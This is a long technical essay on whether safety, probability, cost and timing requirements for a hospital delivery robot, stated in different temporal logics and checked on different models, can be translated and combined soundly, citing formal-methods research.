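A proof assistant can recheck statistical results only in part. Suppose the insurer simulates 500 independent trips under one environment strategy and sees no contact. If the true contact probability were 0.01 or more, the chance of this would be at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. A proof assistant can check that calculation, and can prove that a method which approves robots on such evidence will rarely approve one whose contact probability is 0.01 or more. It cannot prove that this robot's contact probability is below 0.01, because a robot with a higher probability could also complete 500 trips without contact. It also cannot establish that the trips were independent or that the simulator followed the model, so the joint theorem would have to assume both.

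### Definitions that miss the point

A proof checker also cannot check whether a definition matches what a party meant. Two Isabelle formalisations of expected reward differ on runs that never reach their target. Hölzl and Nipkow count such a run as infinite, while Hartmanns and Modderman count it as 0. Under strategy B, Isabelle would therefore accept both a proof that the robot exceeds the finance office's budget and a proof that it stays within it. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they are about different quantities with the same name.

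Published definitions can also be wrong. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) cites research that found an error in the original semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic, a timed logic related to STL. A faithful formalisation of the original would have carried the error into every theorem built on it.

People can test a definition in a proof assistant by proving simple consequences of it and asking the party concerned whether they make sense. The finance office could reject Hartmanns and Modderman's definition without reading any Isabelle, once it learned that a robot that never delivers would count as using no energy. People can also prove that the two definitions agree whenever the robot delivers with probability 1, so the office would have to choose between them only for robots that may fail to deliver.

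## Whether a requirement keeps its meaning in translation

The two Isabelle definitions of expected reward belonged to one logic, so the finance office could compare them and choose one. Translation between logics is harder because the target language may have no formula with the same meaning as the original. Supporters of a single language have to show that such gaps are rare or do little harm. People who would keep several logics, or combine only the tools' conclusions, think the gaps are too common to ignore.

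### What LTL, CTL and PCTL each leave out

CTL, the non-probabilistic relative of PCTL, puts a quantifier in front of every temporal operator: A for "on every run from here" and E for "on some run from here". An engineer could use it to require that the robot can always get back to its charger, wherever it has got to:

A G E F charging.

No LTL formula has this meaning, as two small models show.

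- In model 1, the robot starts in a corridor. At each step it either stays there or goes to the charger, where it remains.
- In model 2, the robot starts in the same corridor and can only stay there.

The CTL formula is true in model 1 and false in model 2. The only run of model 2, staying in the corridor forever, is also a run of model 1, so any LTL formula that holds on every run of model 1 also holds in model 2.

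LTL can also express properties that CTL cannot, such as F G docked, "from some point on, the robot stays docked". Suppose the robot starts docked and either stays there forever or makes a single trip at any time and then stays docked for good. Every run satisfies F G docked. The closest CTL formula is A F A G docked, which requires every run to reach a state from which the robot can no longer leave the dock. If the robot never makes its trip, it could still leave at every step, so that run never reaches such a state and the CTL formula is false. A longer proof shows that no other CTL formula is equivalent to F G docked either.

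Similarly, PCTL can express the insurer's limit on the probability of contact, but LTL cannot. Two Markov chains with the same possible steps satisfy the same LTL formulas, even if the contact probability is 0.005 in one and 0.05 in the other.

For the opposite direction, suppose a door opener works with probability 1/2 at each try, and a porter opens the door after n failures, so the door opens on every run. In a second model, the counter that summons the porter starts only with probability 1/2 after each failure, so there is a run on which it never starts and the door stays shut forever. The LTL formula F open is therefore true of the first model and false of the second. But in both models, the door opens with probability 1/2 at every step until the porter comes, and the probability that the porter comes is positive but shrinks towards 0 as n grows. A PCTL formula contains only a few fixed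 bounds, so for any given formula, there is an n large enough that the formula has the same truth value in both models.

So none of these three logics can serve as the common language for the other two. The single-language plan could still work with a richer logic. For example, CTL* contains both LTL and CTL, and PRISM accepts both "on every run" requirements and probability bounds.

### Ranking policies in 17 formalisms

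The same question arises when requirements are stated as rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating what a system should achieve. In each, an objective ranks all the policies available in an environment, with ties allowed. One formalism can express another if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every finite environment. The paper determines whether one formalism can express the other for all 289 ordered pairs.

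Five practical formalisms turned out to be incomparable, since each can produce a ranking that none of the other four can:

- LTL ranks policies by the probability that a run satisfies a formula.
- Limit-average reward ranks them by the average reward per step in the long run.
- A reward machine has a finite memory of earlier events, and its rewards can depend on that memory. Later rewards count for less.
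- Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on how the policy spreads its choices over the available actions.
- Outer nonlinear Markov reward applies an arbitrary function to the expected total reward.

The most common formalism, Markov reward, is weaker than a reward machine because each reward depends only on the latest step. To prove this, suppose the robot shuttles between an east and a west ward, is equally likely to start in either, and takes lift 1 or lift 2 each time it leaves. The hospital wants it to alternate between the lifts to spread the wear. Policy (1, 2) takes lift 1 from the east ward and lift 2 from the west. The hospital ranks (1, 2) and (2, 1) equally, above (1, 1) and (2, 2).

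Let e₁ and e₂ be the rewards for taking each lift from the east ward, and w₁ and w₂ those for the west. At every step the robot is equally likely to be in either ward. With a discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of each later step, the policy (i, j) has the value

(eᵢ + wⱼ) / (2(1 − γ)).

1. To rank (1, 2) above (1, 1), w₂ must be greater than w₁.
2. To rank (2, 1) above (2, 2), w₁ must be greater than w₂.

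No rewards satisfy both conditions. A reward machine can produce the ranking by storing the last lift used and giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot switches lifts. An LTL formula can also produce it by requiring lift 2 after lift 1 and lift 1 after lift 2.

If nothing in the environment or the policies is random, each policy has a single run, which either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't. The formula can therefore sort policies into only two groups, so it cannot rank three robots that use 8, 10 and 12 units of energy. Limit-average reward ignores anything that happens only once. For example, a robot that bumps into someone on its way to a permanent parking place has the same long-run average as one that gets there without touching anybody.

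Strict priorities are even harder to translate. Suppose the hospital compares policies by their probability of avoiding contact and uses the probability of delivery only to break ties. Subramani and colleagues show that no real-valued score can reproduce this kind of ranking. Each probability of avoiding contact would need its own interval of scores, and no two intervals could overlap. That is impossible because each interval would contain a different fraction, and there are more probabilities than fractions.

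The formalisms at the top of Subramani and colleagues' hierarchy can express everything that those below them can, but the researchers suspect that none of the top formalisms is practical to optimise in general. If that is right, a single language for objectives would either be unable to express some objectives or be hard to use for training.

### A threshold for one fixed policy

The hospital's problem differs because its policy is already fixed and each party only wants to know whether it passes. Some of the gaps disappear when the task is to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, but others remain.

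| Formalism | Ranking it cannot produce | Can a threshold separate the same policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Alternating lifts above repeating one | No |
| Limit-average reward | No contact above one early contact | No |
| LTL | Three levels of energy use | Yes, at any chosen limit |
| Expected score of a run | All policies that meet a probability bound level, and above the rest | Yes |

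For the lifts, the values of policies (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the same sum as those of (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the first two policies cannot both reach a bound that the last two both miss. Limit-average reward gives its two robots equal values, so either both meet a given threshold or neither does. But an LTL formula can accept the robots that use 8 and 10 units and reject the one that uses 12, if the model labels states with the energy used so far.

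The last row concerns requirements like the insurer's. Subramani and colleagues consider a choice between two runs, A and B, and an objective that treats all policies with at least a 0.5 probability of A as equally good and better than the rest. Scoring each run and ranking policies by expected score cannot produce this ordering. Always choosing A must beat always choosing B, so A needs the higher score. But always choosing A must also tie with choosing by a fair coin toss, which requires equal scores. Checking a single policy is still easy, because if A scores 1 and B scores 0, the expected score is the probability of A, which can be compared with 0.5. PCTL's probability operator makes the same comparison.

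These results therefore matter more for training a robot than for checking one. They also don't address part of the hospital's problem, because the 17 formalisms include neither CTL nor PCTL. The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone, although the negative results also hold for policies with memory.

### Turning temporal formulas into rewards

Developers often translate a temporal formula into rewards so that a standard learning algorithm can look for a good policy. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked when this is safe if nobody knows the environment's probabilities in advance. They counted a translation as safe only if every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the formula, whatever those probabilities are. Discounted rewards fail this test even for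 the simple requirement "eventually delivered".

Suppose the robot can take a quick route that delivers in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck. It can also wait for a lift that arrives at each step with probability 0.01 and takes it straight to the ward. Waiting delivers with probability 1, so it is the better policy for the formula. Now pay 1 for a delivery and discount by 0.99 per step. The quick route is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. Waiting is worth

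(0.01 × 0.99) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50,

so the robot learns to take the route that fails on one trip in ten.

A discount factor of 0.9999 fixes this case by making the quick route worth about 0.90 and waiting about 0.99. But if the lift arrives with probability 0.0001 per step, waiting is again worth only about 0.50. Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward avoids this problem, even one that depends on the entire history, and that safety requirements have the same problem. Someone who knows the lift's arrival probability can choose a suitable discount factor, so the theorem is less of an obstacle when the world model is known.

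Limit-average rewards preserve meaning better. A reward machine can assign a reward of 0 at every step before delivery and 1 at every step afterwards. The long-run average is then 1 on runs with a delivery and 0 on runs without one, so its expected value equals the probability of delivery, which is 0.9 under environment strategy B. A similar machine gives the probability of contact, so both of the insurer's limits can become reward bounds without changing their meaning.

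The method fails for requirements that something happen infinitely often. Suppose one robot is certain to visit its charger once every 1,000 steps. Another parks at the charger forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise never gets there. The first satisfies "infinitely often at the charger" with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.9. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for each step at the charger, their average rewards are 0.001 and 0.9, so the second robot ranks higher even though the first is more likely to meet the requirement. Alur and colleagues show that every machine that reads only the labels has this weakness, because visits can always be made rare enough to produce a wrong ranking. Their proof does not rule out a machine built for one particular environment.

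A second limit concerns what a learner can guarantee. Suppose an algorithm must find a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of trials that doesn't depend on the environment's unknown probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this is possible only for LTL formulas whose truth can always be decided within a fixed number of steps.

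Their argument uses two environments that look alike. Imagine two buttons, one of which eventually opens a door while the other eventually locks the robot in. Each press has an effect only with probability p, and the robot doesn't know which button is which. Until a press has an effect, it can only guess. To choose well with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 presses when p is 0.001 and about 161,000 when p is 0.00001. Since p could be smaller still, no number is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with existing algorithms, which needed more samples as p fell.

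"No contact in the next 100 steps" is learnable in this sense, while the nurses' rule, which has no time limit, is not. Knowing a minimum value for p removes the difficulty. The theorem applies to learning in an unknown environment, so the nurses' rule can still be checked on a fixed policy in a known model.

More recent work makes the translation more practical but doesn't overturn these limits. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, notes that earlier methods with optimality guarantees needed very many samples and left it unclear how to set their key parameters. Shao's algorithm for LTL objectives is provably optimal and needs fewer samples. An algorithm can eventually learn the best policy, and do so faster than earlier ones, even if no one can say beforehand how many trials will be enough.

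### A stronger formula is enough

So far, "the same meaning" has been the standard. The comorphisms that link logics in Hets also have to preserve truth in both directions. A guarantee needs less. Let φ be the original requirement and τ(φ) its translation. The hospital needs only that, for every model M,

if M ⊨ τ(φ), then M ⊨ φ.

If a tool proves the translated formula, the original holds too. Likewise, if the translations of several requirements all hold in one model under every environment strategy, so do the originals.

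Take the 0.99 limit on clean trips, with a delivery and no contact, which goes beyond PCTL:

P≥0.99 (F delivered ∧ G ¬contact).

A PCTL tool can check a stronger formula instead:

P≥0.995 (F delivered) ∧ P≤0.005 (F contact).

A trip goes wrong only if the robot fails to deliver or touches someone. If each failure has a probability of at most 0.005, the probability that at least one happens is at most 0.01, so the original requirement follows. This holds whether or not the two failures tend to occur together.

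The price is that the hospital will turn away some good robots. Consider two that meet the original requirement.

- Robot X never touches anyone and delivers with probability 0.992. It fails the 0.995 limit.
- Robot Y completes 99% of its trips without trouble. On the other 1%, it bumps into someone and shuts down before delivering. It fails both limits.

The insurer could accept X by dividing the permitted 0.01 differently, setting the limits at 0.992 for delivery and 0.002 for contact. No division would let it accept Y, which needs the whole 0.01 for each limit, because the PCTL version counts Y's bad trips twice. An exact formula counts them once.

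The finance office can likewise adopt a stronger rule, that the robot never uses more than 12 units on any run. This guarantees an expected use of at most 12 when stuck runs count for the energy they have used, and LTL can express it in a model that tracks energy. However, the rule would reject a robot that uses 8 units on 99% of its trips and 20 on the rest, although its average is only 8.12. Similarly, in CTL, A F A G docked is a safe replacement for F G docked, but it wrongly rejects the robot that could still make one last trip.

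When a translation is one-way, a "no" from the translated check is inconclusive, so nobody should report it as a violation of the original requirement. Assumptions may become weaker in translation but not stronger, which is the reverse of the rule for requirements. Suppose a verdict is meant to cover any corridor where staff eventually clear a blocked path. If the translator replaces "eventually" with "within five minutes", the tool proves delivery only for corridors where staff clear the path that quickly, and the hospital would be wrong to rely on the result elsewhere.

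This partly answers the strongest expressiveness objection to a common language, since a sound check is possible even when the language has no exact equivalent of a requirement. But a one-way translation can be too strict. The formula "false" implies every requirement, so it is a valid one-way translation of all of them, even though it rejects every robot. Translations between that extreme and an exact one should be judged by how many acceptable policies they make the hospital reject. Zave and Jackson accepted that a common semantics would shift some meanings slightly, and a one-way proof would at least show that a shift doesn't weaken the requirement.

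### Whether people recognise their own requirements

All of this assumes that φ is what the party wanted. The nurses started with a sentence, and somebody translated it into an LTL formula before any tool was involved.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how often this step goes wrong. They ran four rounds of surveys over two years. The first collected typical mistakes from 90 students. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, and judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula.

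| Group | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, and it is writing that determines what the tool will check. The most common mistake was to leave out "always". For the nurses' rule, that would give

alarm → X stopped

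instead of G (alarm → X stopped). The short version restricts only the first moment of a run. If no alarm is sounding when the robot starts, it is true however the robot behaves later, and a verifier would correctly report success.

Many participants also misread "until". In LTL, "slow until delivered" requires a delivery at some point, but half of the first group of students and nine of the 11 in the last round read it as allowing the delivery never to happen. Greenman and colleagues caution that their participants had no tool to show them what a formula meant, which might have prevented some errors. A real contractor would have better tools, but also longer requirements than the short sentences in the study.

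People do worse when they have to judge whether a specification is good enough. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people a simplified game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 game positions, each with an STL specification for one team's plans, and had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer yes, answer no because some such plans would lose, or answer no because no plan could meet the specification. Average accuracy was 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

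Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 who rated themselves most familiar were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The most worrying result for the hospital is a bias towards approval, as participants were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one plan that works instead of considering every possible plan.

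Participants in the game had to read a formula and also reason about every plan it permits. A nurse who signs off a formula has to do the same. If the formula is too weak, her signature is poor evidence that it captures her rule.

These findings support both sides of the dispute. A common language adds a second formula that the nurses might not recognise, but keeping their LTL formula doesn't help if it was already wrong. If somebody has proved that the common version implies the LTL version, the nurses don't need to read the common version.

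Examples are probably a better test than formulas. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people sample behaviour alongside a specification and asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. The hospital could show the nurses a run in which the robot starts quietly, an alarm sounds at step 5 and the robot is still moving at step 6. The formula without "always" permits this run, but a nurse who knows no logic would immediately see that it shouldn't be allowed.

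### Language models as translators

Engineers also now use language models to turn written requirements into temporal logic. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that this needs accurate human supervision because the models make errors and hallucinate. It gives no error rate, and models have improved a great deal since July 2025. Whatever the current rate is, the advice has a weakness because the supervisor has to notice when a plausible formula is wrong, and participants in the capture-the-flag study did this badly.

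A more reliable check would use the logic itself. The hospital could ask for two independent translations of the nurses' sentence and have a solver decide whether they are equivalent, which is always possible for LTL. If they differ, the solver can produce a run that satisfies one and violates the other, and the nurses can say whether that run should be allowed. Two translations with the same mistake would pass, so agreement is only moderate evidence that they are correct. The check is more likely to expose an ambiguous sentence. In the LTL surveys, some participants took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light must be off first and others didn't, and only the person who wrote the sentence can say which meaning was intended.

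### What would settle the dispute

More inexpressibility theorems would probably change few minds, because a supporter of one language can choose a richer logic or accept a stronger formula. The disagreement is mostly about the drawbacks of doing so, and two measurements would reveal them.

The first study would translate real sets of requirements, written by different parties for the same system, into a proposed common language, then check many candidate policies against both versions. Any policy that passes the translation but fails the original shows that the translation is unsound. In the reverse case, the translation has rejected a policy that the original accepts. Few hospitals would object if a common language rejected one acceptable robot in a thousand, but they would if it rejected a third of them.

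In the second, nurses, insurers and engineers would mark sample runs as acceptable or not before seeing any formula. Researchers would then compare those answers with the original formulas and with the translations. For requirements about probability, the parties would have to judge sets of runs, since no single run can violate a probability limit of 0.01. If most mismatches were already present in the original formulas, the choice of common language would matter less than the first step from English into logic. If they appeared mainly in the translations, the parties would have good reason to keep their own logics.

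## Whether results proved on different models hold of one system

Even if every formula keeps its meaning, the tools check the formulas on different models. The nurses' model, M1, is a finite graph of possible steps. The insurer and the finance office use M2, a Markov model, and the safety engineer's M3 describes how distances change over time.

The joint claim is about W, the detailed model that includes the steps, probabilities and distances, so each verdict proved on its own model must also hold for W.

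Every pair of models can be consistent even when no single system fits them all, so comparing models two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose the hospital has three fire doors. In M1 exactly one of doors 1 and 2 is open at any time, in M2 exactly one of doors 2 and 3, and in M3 exactly one of doors 3 and 1. Any two of these models can describe the same building, but all three cannot. If door 1 is open, door 2 is shut and door 3 is open, so M3 requires door 1 to be shut. If door 1 is shut, the same reasoning requires it to be open.

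### When the simple model can imitate the detailed one

For LTL, the condition is that M1 can imitate everything W does. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* gives the standard definition, called simulation. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) requires a way of pairing states of W with states of M1 such that

- every initial state of W has an initial partner in M1,
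- partners agree on every basic term that the formula uses, and
- whenever W can step from s to s′, M1 can step from any partner of s to some partner of s′.

Following any run of W one step at a time in M1 gives a run of M1 with the same labels. So if the nurses' rule holds on every run of M1, it also holds on every run of W.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long used this idea in *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994) to check circuits, including one with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. They replaced the values of each variable with a smaller set of abstract values, and let an abstract state take a step whenever any of the states it represents could.

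Only a "yes" is certain to carry over from a merged model to W. Suppose W has 200 positions along the corridor, and the robot moves forward one position per step until it reaches the ward. An analyst merges the 200 positions into a single state, "corridor". Most steps lead from one corridor position to another, so the merged model can step from "corridor" back to "corridor" and can repeat this forever. That run makes "F delivered" false in the merged model, although it is true in W. The analyst has to replay the counterexample in W to find out whether it is real.

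Claims that something is possible don't carry over from the merged model to W either. If the robot can reach its charger from one corridor position, in the merged model it can do so from all of them. So "the robot can always get back to its charger" may be true of the merged model but false of W.

Leaving something out of M1 is a more dangerous mistake. If the modeller forgot that an alarm can sound while the robot is in the lift, W has a step with no match in M1, and the nurses' verdict doesn't cover that step.

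### Why probability bounds need more

Models W and M2 have the same two states, "clear" and "contact". In W, the robot moves from "clear" to "contact" with probability 0.05 at each step and otherwise stays in "clear". In M2, the probability is 0.005. In both models, once the robot reaches "contact", it stays there.

The possible steps are the same, so each model simulates the other and LTL verdicts carry over. But

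P≤0.01 (X contact)

is true of M2 and false of W. Over ten steps, the probability of a contact is about 0.05 in M2 and 0.40 in W.

Probabilistic bisimulation is a stricter relation that does preserve such bounds. It groups the states of both models so that states in the same group have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each group. For example, an analyst can merge the left and right lanes of the corridor if both lead to a contact with probability 0.01 and to a delivery with probability 0.99. If the right lane led to a contact with probability 0.03, merging them would change the insurer's result.

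When the environment has choices, each choice in one model must match a choice, or a random mixture of choices, in the other. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata*, explain that bisimilar states satisfy exactly the same PCTL and PCTL* formulas. The reverse, that states satisfying the same formulas are bisimilar, holds for Markov chains but not for models with open choices. In an example adapted from theirs, which matters for joint claims, the environment can choose between the first two rows below in one model and among all three in another.

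| Choice | Delivers | Turns back | Gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Adding the third choice does not change the highest or lowest probability of any set of outcomes, so no PCTL formula distinguishes the two models. However, no mixture of the first two choices equals the third, and the models are not bisimilar. A multi-objective query can distinguish them, such as whether some strategy delivers with probability at least 0.4 and turns back with probability at most 0.3. Choice 3 meets both bounds. Without it, only choice 1 turns back with probability at most 0.3, and it delivers with probability 0.3.

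The insurer doesn't always need an exact match. Suppose the modeller knows only that the probability of a contact at each step is between 0.001 and 0.002. M2 can let the environment choose any value in that range. Every strategy in W then has a counterpart in M2, so a limit that holds for every strategy of M2 also holds in W. However, a robot that would pass in W may fail in M2.

### How far a probability can drift

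Modellers usually estimate probabilities from data, so M2 and W will rarely match exactly. A relation called ε-bisimulation allows small differences. Related states must have the same labels, and if one moves into a set of states with probability p, the other must move into states related to that set with probability at least p − ε.

The differences can add up over a trip. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved that for any property decided within k steps, the probabilities in the two models differ by at most

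1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is never more than kε.

| Steps | Largest drift if ε = 0.0001 | Largest drift if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0952 |
| 1,000 | 0.0952 | 0.6323 |

Suppose M2 gives a probability of 0.004 for a contact within 60 steps, and ε is 0.0001. The drift is at most 0.00598, so the probability in W is at most 0.00998, just inside the insurer's limit. With 600 steps the drift could reach 0.058, and the result would no longer show the insurer that the limit is met.

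No smaller general bound is possible, because if contact is impossible in one model and has probability ε at each step in the other, the difference after k steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. But the bound can be far too pessimistic for a particular pair of models. Suppose a robot will turn left or right two steps from now, depending on a coin toss. In one model it tosses the coin now, and in the other it tosses the coin one step from now. Both models produce the same visible runs with the same probabilities, but they are not ε-bisimilar for any ε below one half.

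The insurer's limits have no deadline, and the bound approaches 1 as k grows. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives a more useful bound for reaching a goal at any time. It groups equivalent states and multiplies ε by the expected number of moves between groups before the run reaches the goal or can no longer reach it. If trips average 40 such moves and ε is 0.0001, the drift is at most 0.004, however long some trips take.

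A small difference in probability can still matter greatly to the finance office. Suppose W has a one-in-a-million chance of getting stuck that M2 lacks. The probability of delivery then differs by only 0.000001, but under PRISM's rule for stuck runs, the expected energy until delivery is 10 units in M2 and infinite in W. Bian and Abate left expected rewards for later work.

A weaker definition of "nearly the same" in the literature compares only the probabilities of entering whole groups of linked states. Bian and Abate use a chain like the one below to show that this definition gives no useful bound, however small ε is. If the corridor has 101 places, numbered from 0 to 100, and the probability of a contact at the next step is the place's number as a percentage, then neighbouring places differ by only 0.01 and the weaker definition links all 101 into one group. It therefore treats a robot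 that goes to place 0 as nearly equivalent to one that goes to place 100, even though the first never touches anyone within two steps and the second always does.

In continuous-time models, the rates of events matter as well as their probabilities. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, allow an error of ε in each probability and a separate percentage error in the rate at which the system leaves each state. An older method limits only the absolute change in each rate, which can be misleading. In their example, raising one rate from 10 to 11 changes a probability from 1/2 to 11/21, while another change that is no larger by the older measure cuts a probability from 1/2 to 1/21. Their method distinguishes the two cases and bounds how much the probability of reaching a goal before a deadline can change.

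These results also connect continuous quantities to finite models. Bian and Abate modelled the weather at a resort, where the chance of rain depends on humidity, and divided humidity into 1,000 bands. The finite model gave a probability of 0.365437 for two consecutive rainy days within three days. The exact answer was 0.365845, a difference well within the error bound of 0.003 that they had calculated in advance. The hospital could divide up distances in the same way, provided that M3 assigns probabilities to people's movements. If M3 only lists the possible movements, it has no probabilities to compare with M2's.

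### What happens between two readings

M3 runs in continuous time, whereas a simulator or sensor gives readings at intervals. Let L be the fastest rate at which the distance can change and Δ the time between readings. Every moment is within Δ/2 of a reading, so the distance can be at most LΔ/2 lower than the nearest reading. To keep the distance above c metres at every moment, it is enough for all the readings to be above

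c + LΔ/2.

If the distance can change by at most 2 metres per second and is read every 0.1 seconds, this gives the familiar threshold of 0.6 metres. If staff might run and the distance could change by 5 metres per second, the readings would have to stay above 0.75 metres. Any sensor error has to be added to these thresholds.

A more careful check uses pairs of consecutive readings. Between readings x and y, the distance cannot fall below (x + y − LΔ)/2. With readings of 0.56 and 0.70 metres, the lowest possible value is 0.53 metres, so this pair is safe even though one reading is below 0.6 metres.

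STL's robustness value makes the margin easy to apply, because if the value calculated from the readings is above LΔ/2, the engineer's rule holds at every moment between readings. In the engineer's search for violations, the lowest robustness over 10,000 simulations was 0.07. If the simulator recorded the distance every 0.1 seconds, the margin is 0.1, so the robot may have come too close between readings in those simulations.

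For formulas that combine thresholds with "and", "or", "always" and "eventually", each "always" nested inside another adds a further LΔ/2 to the margin, as long as the time windows begin and end at readings. "Eventually" adds nothing, because if a reading meets the condition, the condition holds at that moment. Similarly, a reading of 0.4 metres needs no margin because it is a real violation.

Alarms are either on or off, so a speed limit is no help with them. Furia and Rossi (2009), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, deal with conditions of this kind. Metric temporal logic resembles STL but uses basic terms that are true or false. They assume that each combination of truth values lasts at least one sampling period, so that nothing can switch on and off unseen between readings. For formulas without nested temporal operators, a result about the readings then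 carries over to continuous time with a small change to its time window:

- "always" covers a window that is shorter by one period at each end, and
- "eventually" covers a window that is longer by one period at each end.

With one reading per second, "always between 2 and 5 seconds from now" becomes "always between 3 and 4 seconds from now", and "eventually between 2 and 5" becomes "eventually between 1 and 6". An engineer who takes ten readings a second should therefore check that the robot stops within 1.9 seconds of an alarm to guarantee that it stops within 2.

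The two methods rest on different assumptions. Someone limited to 2 metres per second can still come within half a metre for only a hundredth of a second, so Furia and Rossi's assumption may fail for "too close". The engineer should use the distance margin for that condition and keep Furia and Rossi's method for alarms that ring for at least, say, a second.

The result can fail when temporal operators are nested. Suppose a requirement asks for a moment from which a light stays on for a full sampling period. A light that stays on for one and a half periods meets it, but that time may contain only one reading, and the sampled version of the formula needs two. Untimed LTL formulas can be nested safely when going from continuous time to readings. Relating the two is worthwhile because full metric temporal logic is undecidable over continuous time but decidable over readings.

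### Linking several stochastic models with ULTIMATE

The methods so far compare models of the same thing. Engineers also build models of different parts of a system, and the result from one may be an input to another. In *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, Calinescu and colleagues introduce ULTIMATE, a tool that verifies such models together.

Their main example is a robot arm that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. It has four models:

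- A continuous-time Markov chain gives the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds.
- A discrete-time chain describes how accurately machine-learning classifiers detect whether the person is content.
- Another discrete-time chain determines how often the robot uses each classifier.
- A decision process with hidden states describes the dressing itself, in which the robot cannot directly observe whether the person is content.

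The fourth model requires the probability from the first and the accuracies from the second. The second and third models depend on each other's results, because the choice of classifier affects accuracy, which in turn affects the choice.

ULTIMATE draws a graph of these dependencies and finds the groups of models that depend on each other in a loop. It works through the groups in order, starting with those that need nothing from the others. It estimates outside quantities, such as the speed of the arm, from data or expert knowledge. For a loop, it sets up equations and solves them. A simple loop might be

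detection = 0.2 + 0.6 × lighting and lighting = 0.1 + 0.5 × detection,

where the first value is the probability that a sensor detects movement and the second is the probability that the lights are bright. The solution is about 0.37 for detection and 0.29 for lighting. If the models are simple enough, a model checker produces the equations as formulas. Otherwise, ULTIMATE tries different values, reruns the model checker and looks for those that come closest to agreeing. It then sends the completed model to PRISM, Storm or PRISM-games.

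Calinescu and colleagues tested the method on five systems, including a robot fleet with a human supervisor and two robots crossing the same grid. Three of the five had loops. Every property they timed took between 0.03 and 3.1 seconds to check on a laptop. The examples show that the method works for varied combinations of models, but they give little evidence of how it would perform on very large ones.

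The proof that the algorithm returns the correct value assumes that the solver finds the relevant solution to each loop. A loop can have more than one solution. For instance, x = y² and y = x hold when both variables are 0 and when both are 1. Someone then has to show which solution describes the real system.

Passing a single number between models can also lose information. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.9 that the lift works on a given day, and the delivery model uses this number for both the outward and the return journey. A Markov chain that samples the lift's condition independently for each journey gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for a complete trip. But if the lift either works all day or not at all, the right answer is 0.9. To get this result, the modeller has to add a state that records whether the lift is working.

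If the environment makes the choices in one model, the value passed to another model must be conservative. ULTIMATE's robot-fleet example uses each robot's highest probability of success, which is reasonable because the designers choose the robots' routes. The hospital doesn't choose between strategies A and B, so it would need the lowest probability of delivery.

All the model types that ULTIMATE supports are stochastic. The nurses, the insurer and the finance office could use it, since its logics include LTL, PCTL and rewards. It does not support the engineer's differential equations or STL rule, so someone would first have to turn M3 into a finite stochastic model or reduce its result to a number. Each run of ULTIMATE also verifies only one property of one model, so the hospital would still have to combine the verdicts itself.

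### Aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have used very different models to analyse ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The version for large aircraft tells pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can recommend turns. The developers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, calculate the best advice for each situation and store it in a large table.

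Von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied probabilistic model checking in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014). Existing tools didn't suit the problem, so they wrote VeriCA. Their results concern probabilities in a discrete model of encounters and depend on how well that model represents pilots, sensors and the other aircraft.

According to Sogokon and colleagues, the danger of collisions between manned aircraft motivated a second analysis, by Jeannin and co-authors in 2015. This team used differential dynamic logic, the logic of physical motion behind KeYmaera X, to work out the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice is safe. The proof covers continuous motion with no sampling gaps, but it assumes that the other aircraft keeps to a simple course and that the pilot follows the advice promptly enough. It contains no probabilities. When the team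 compared the proved regions with the table, they found situations in which the table's advice fell outside those regions.

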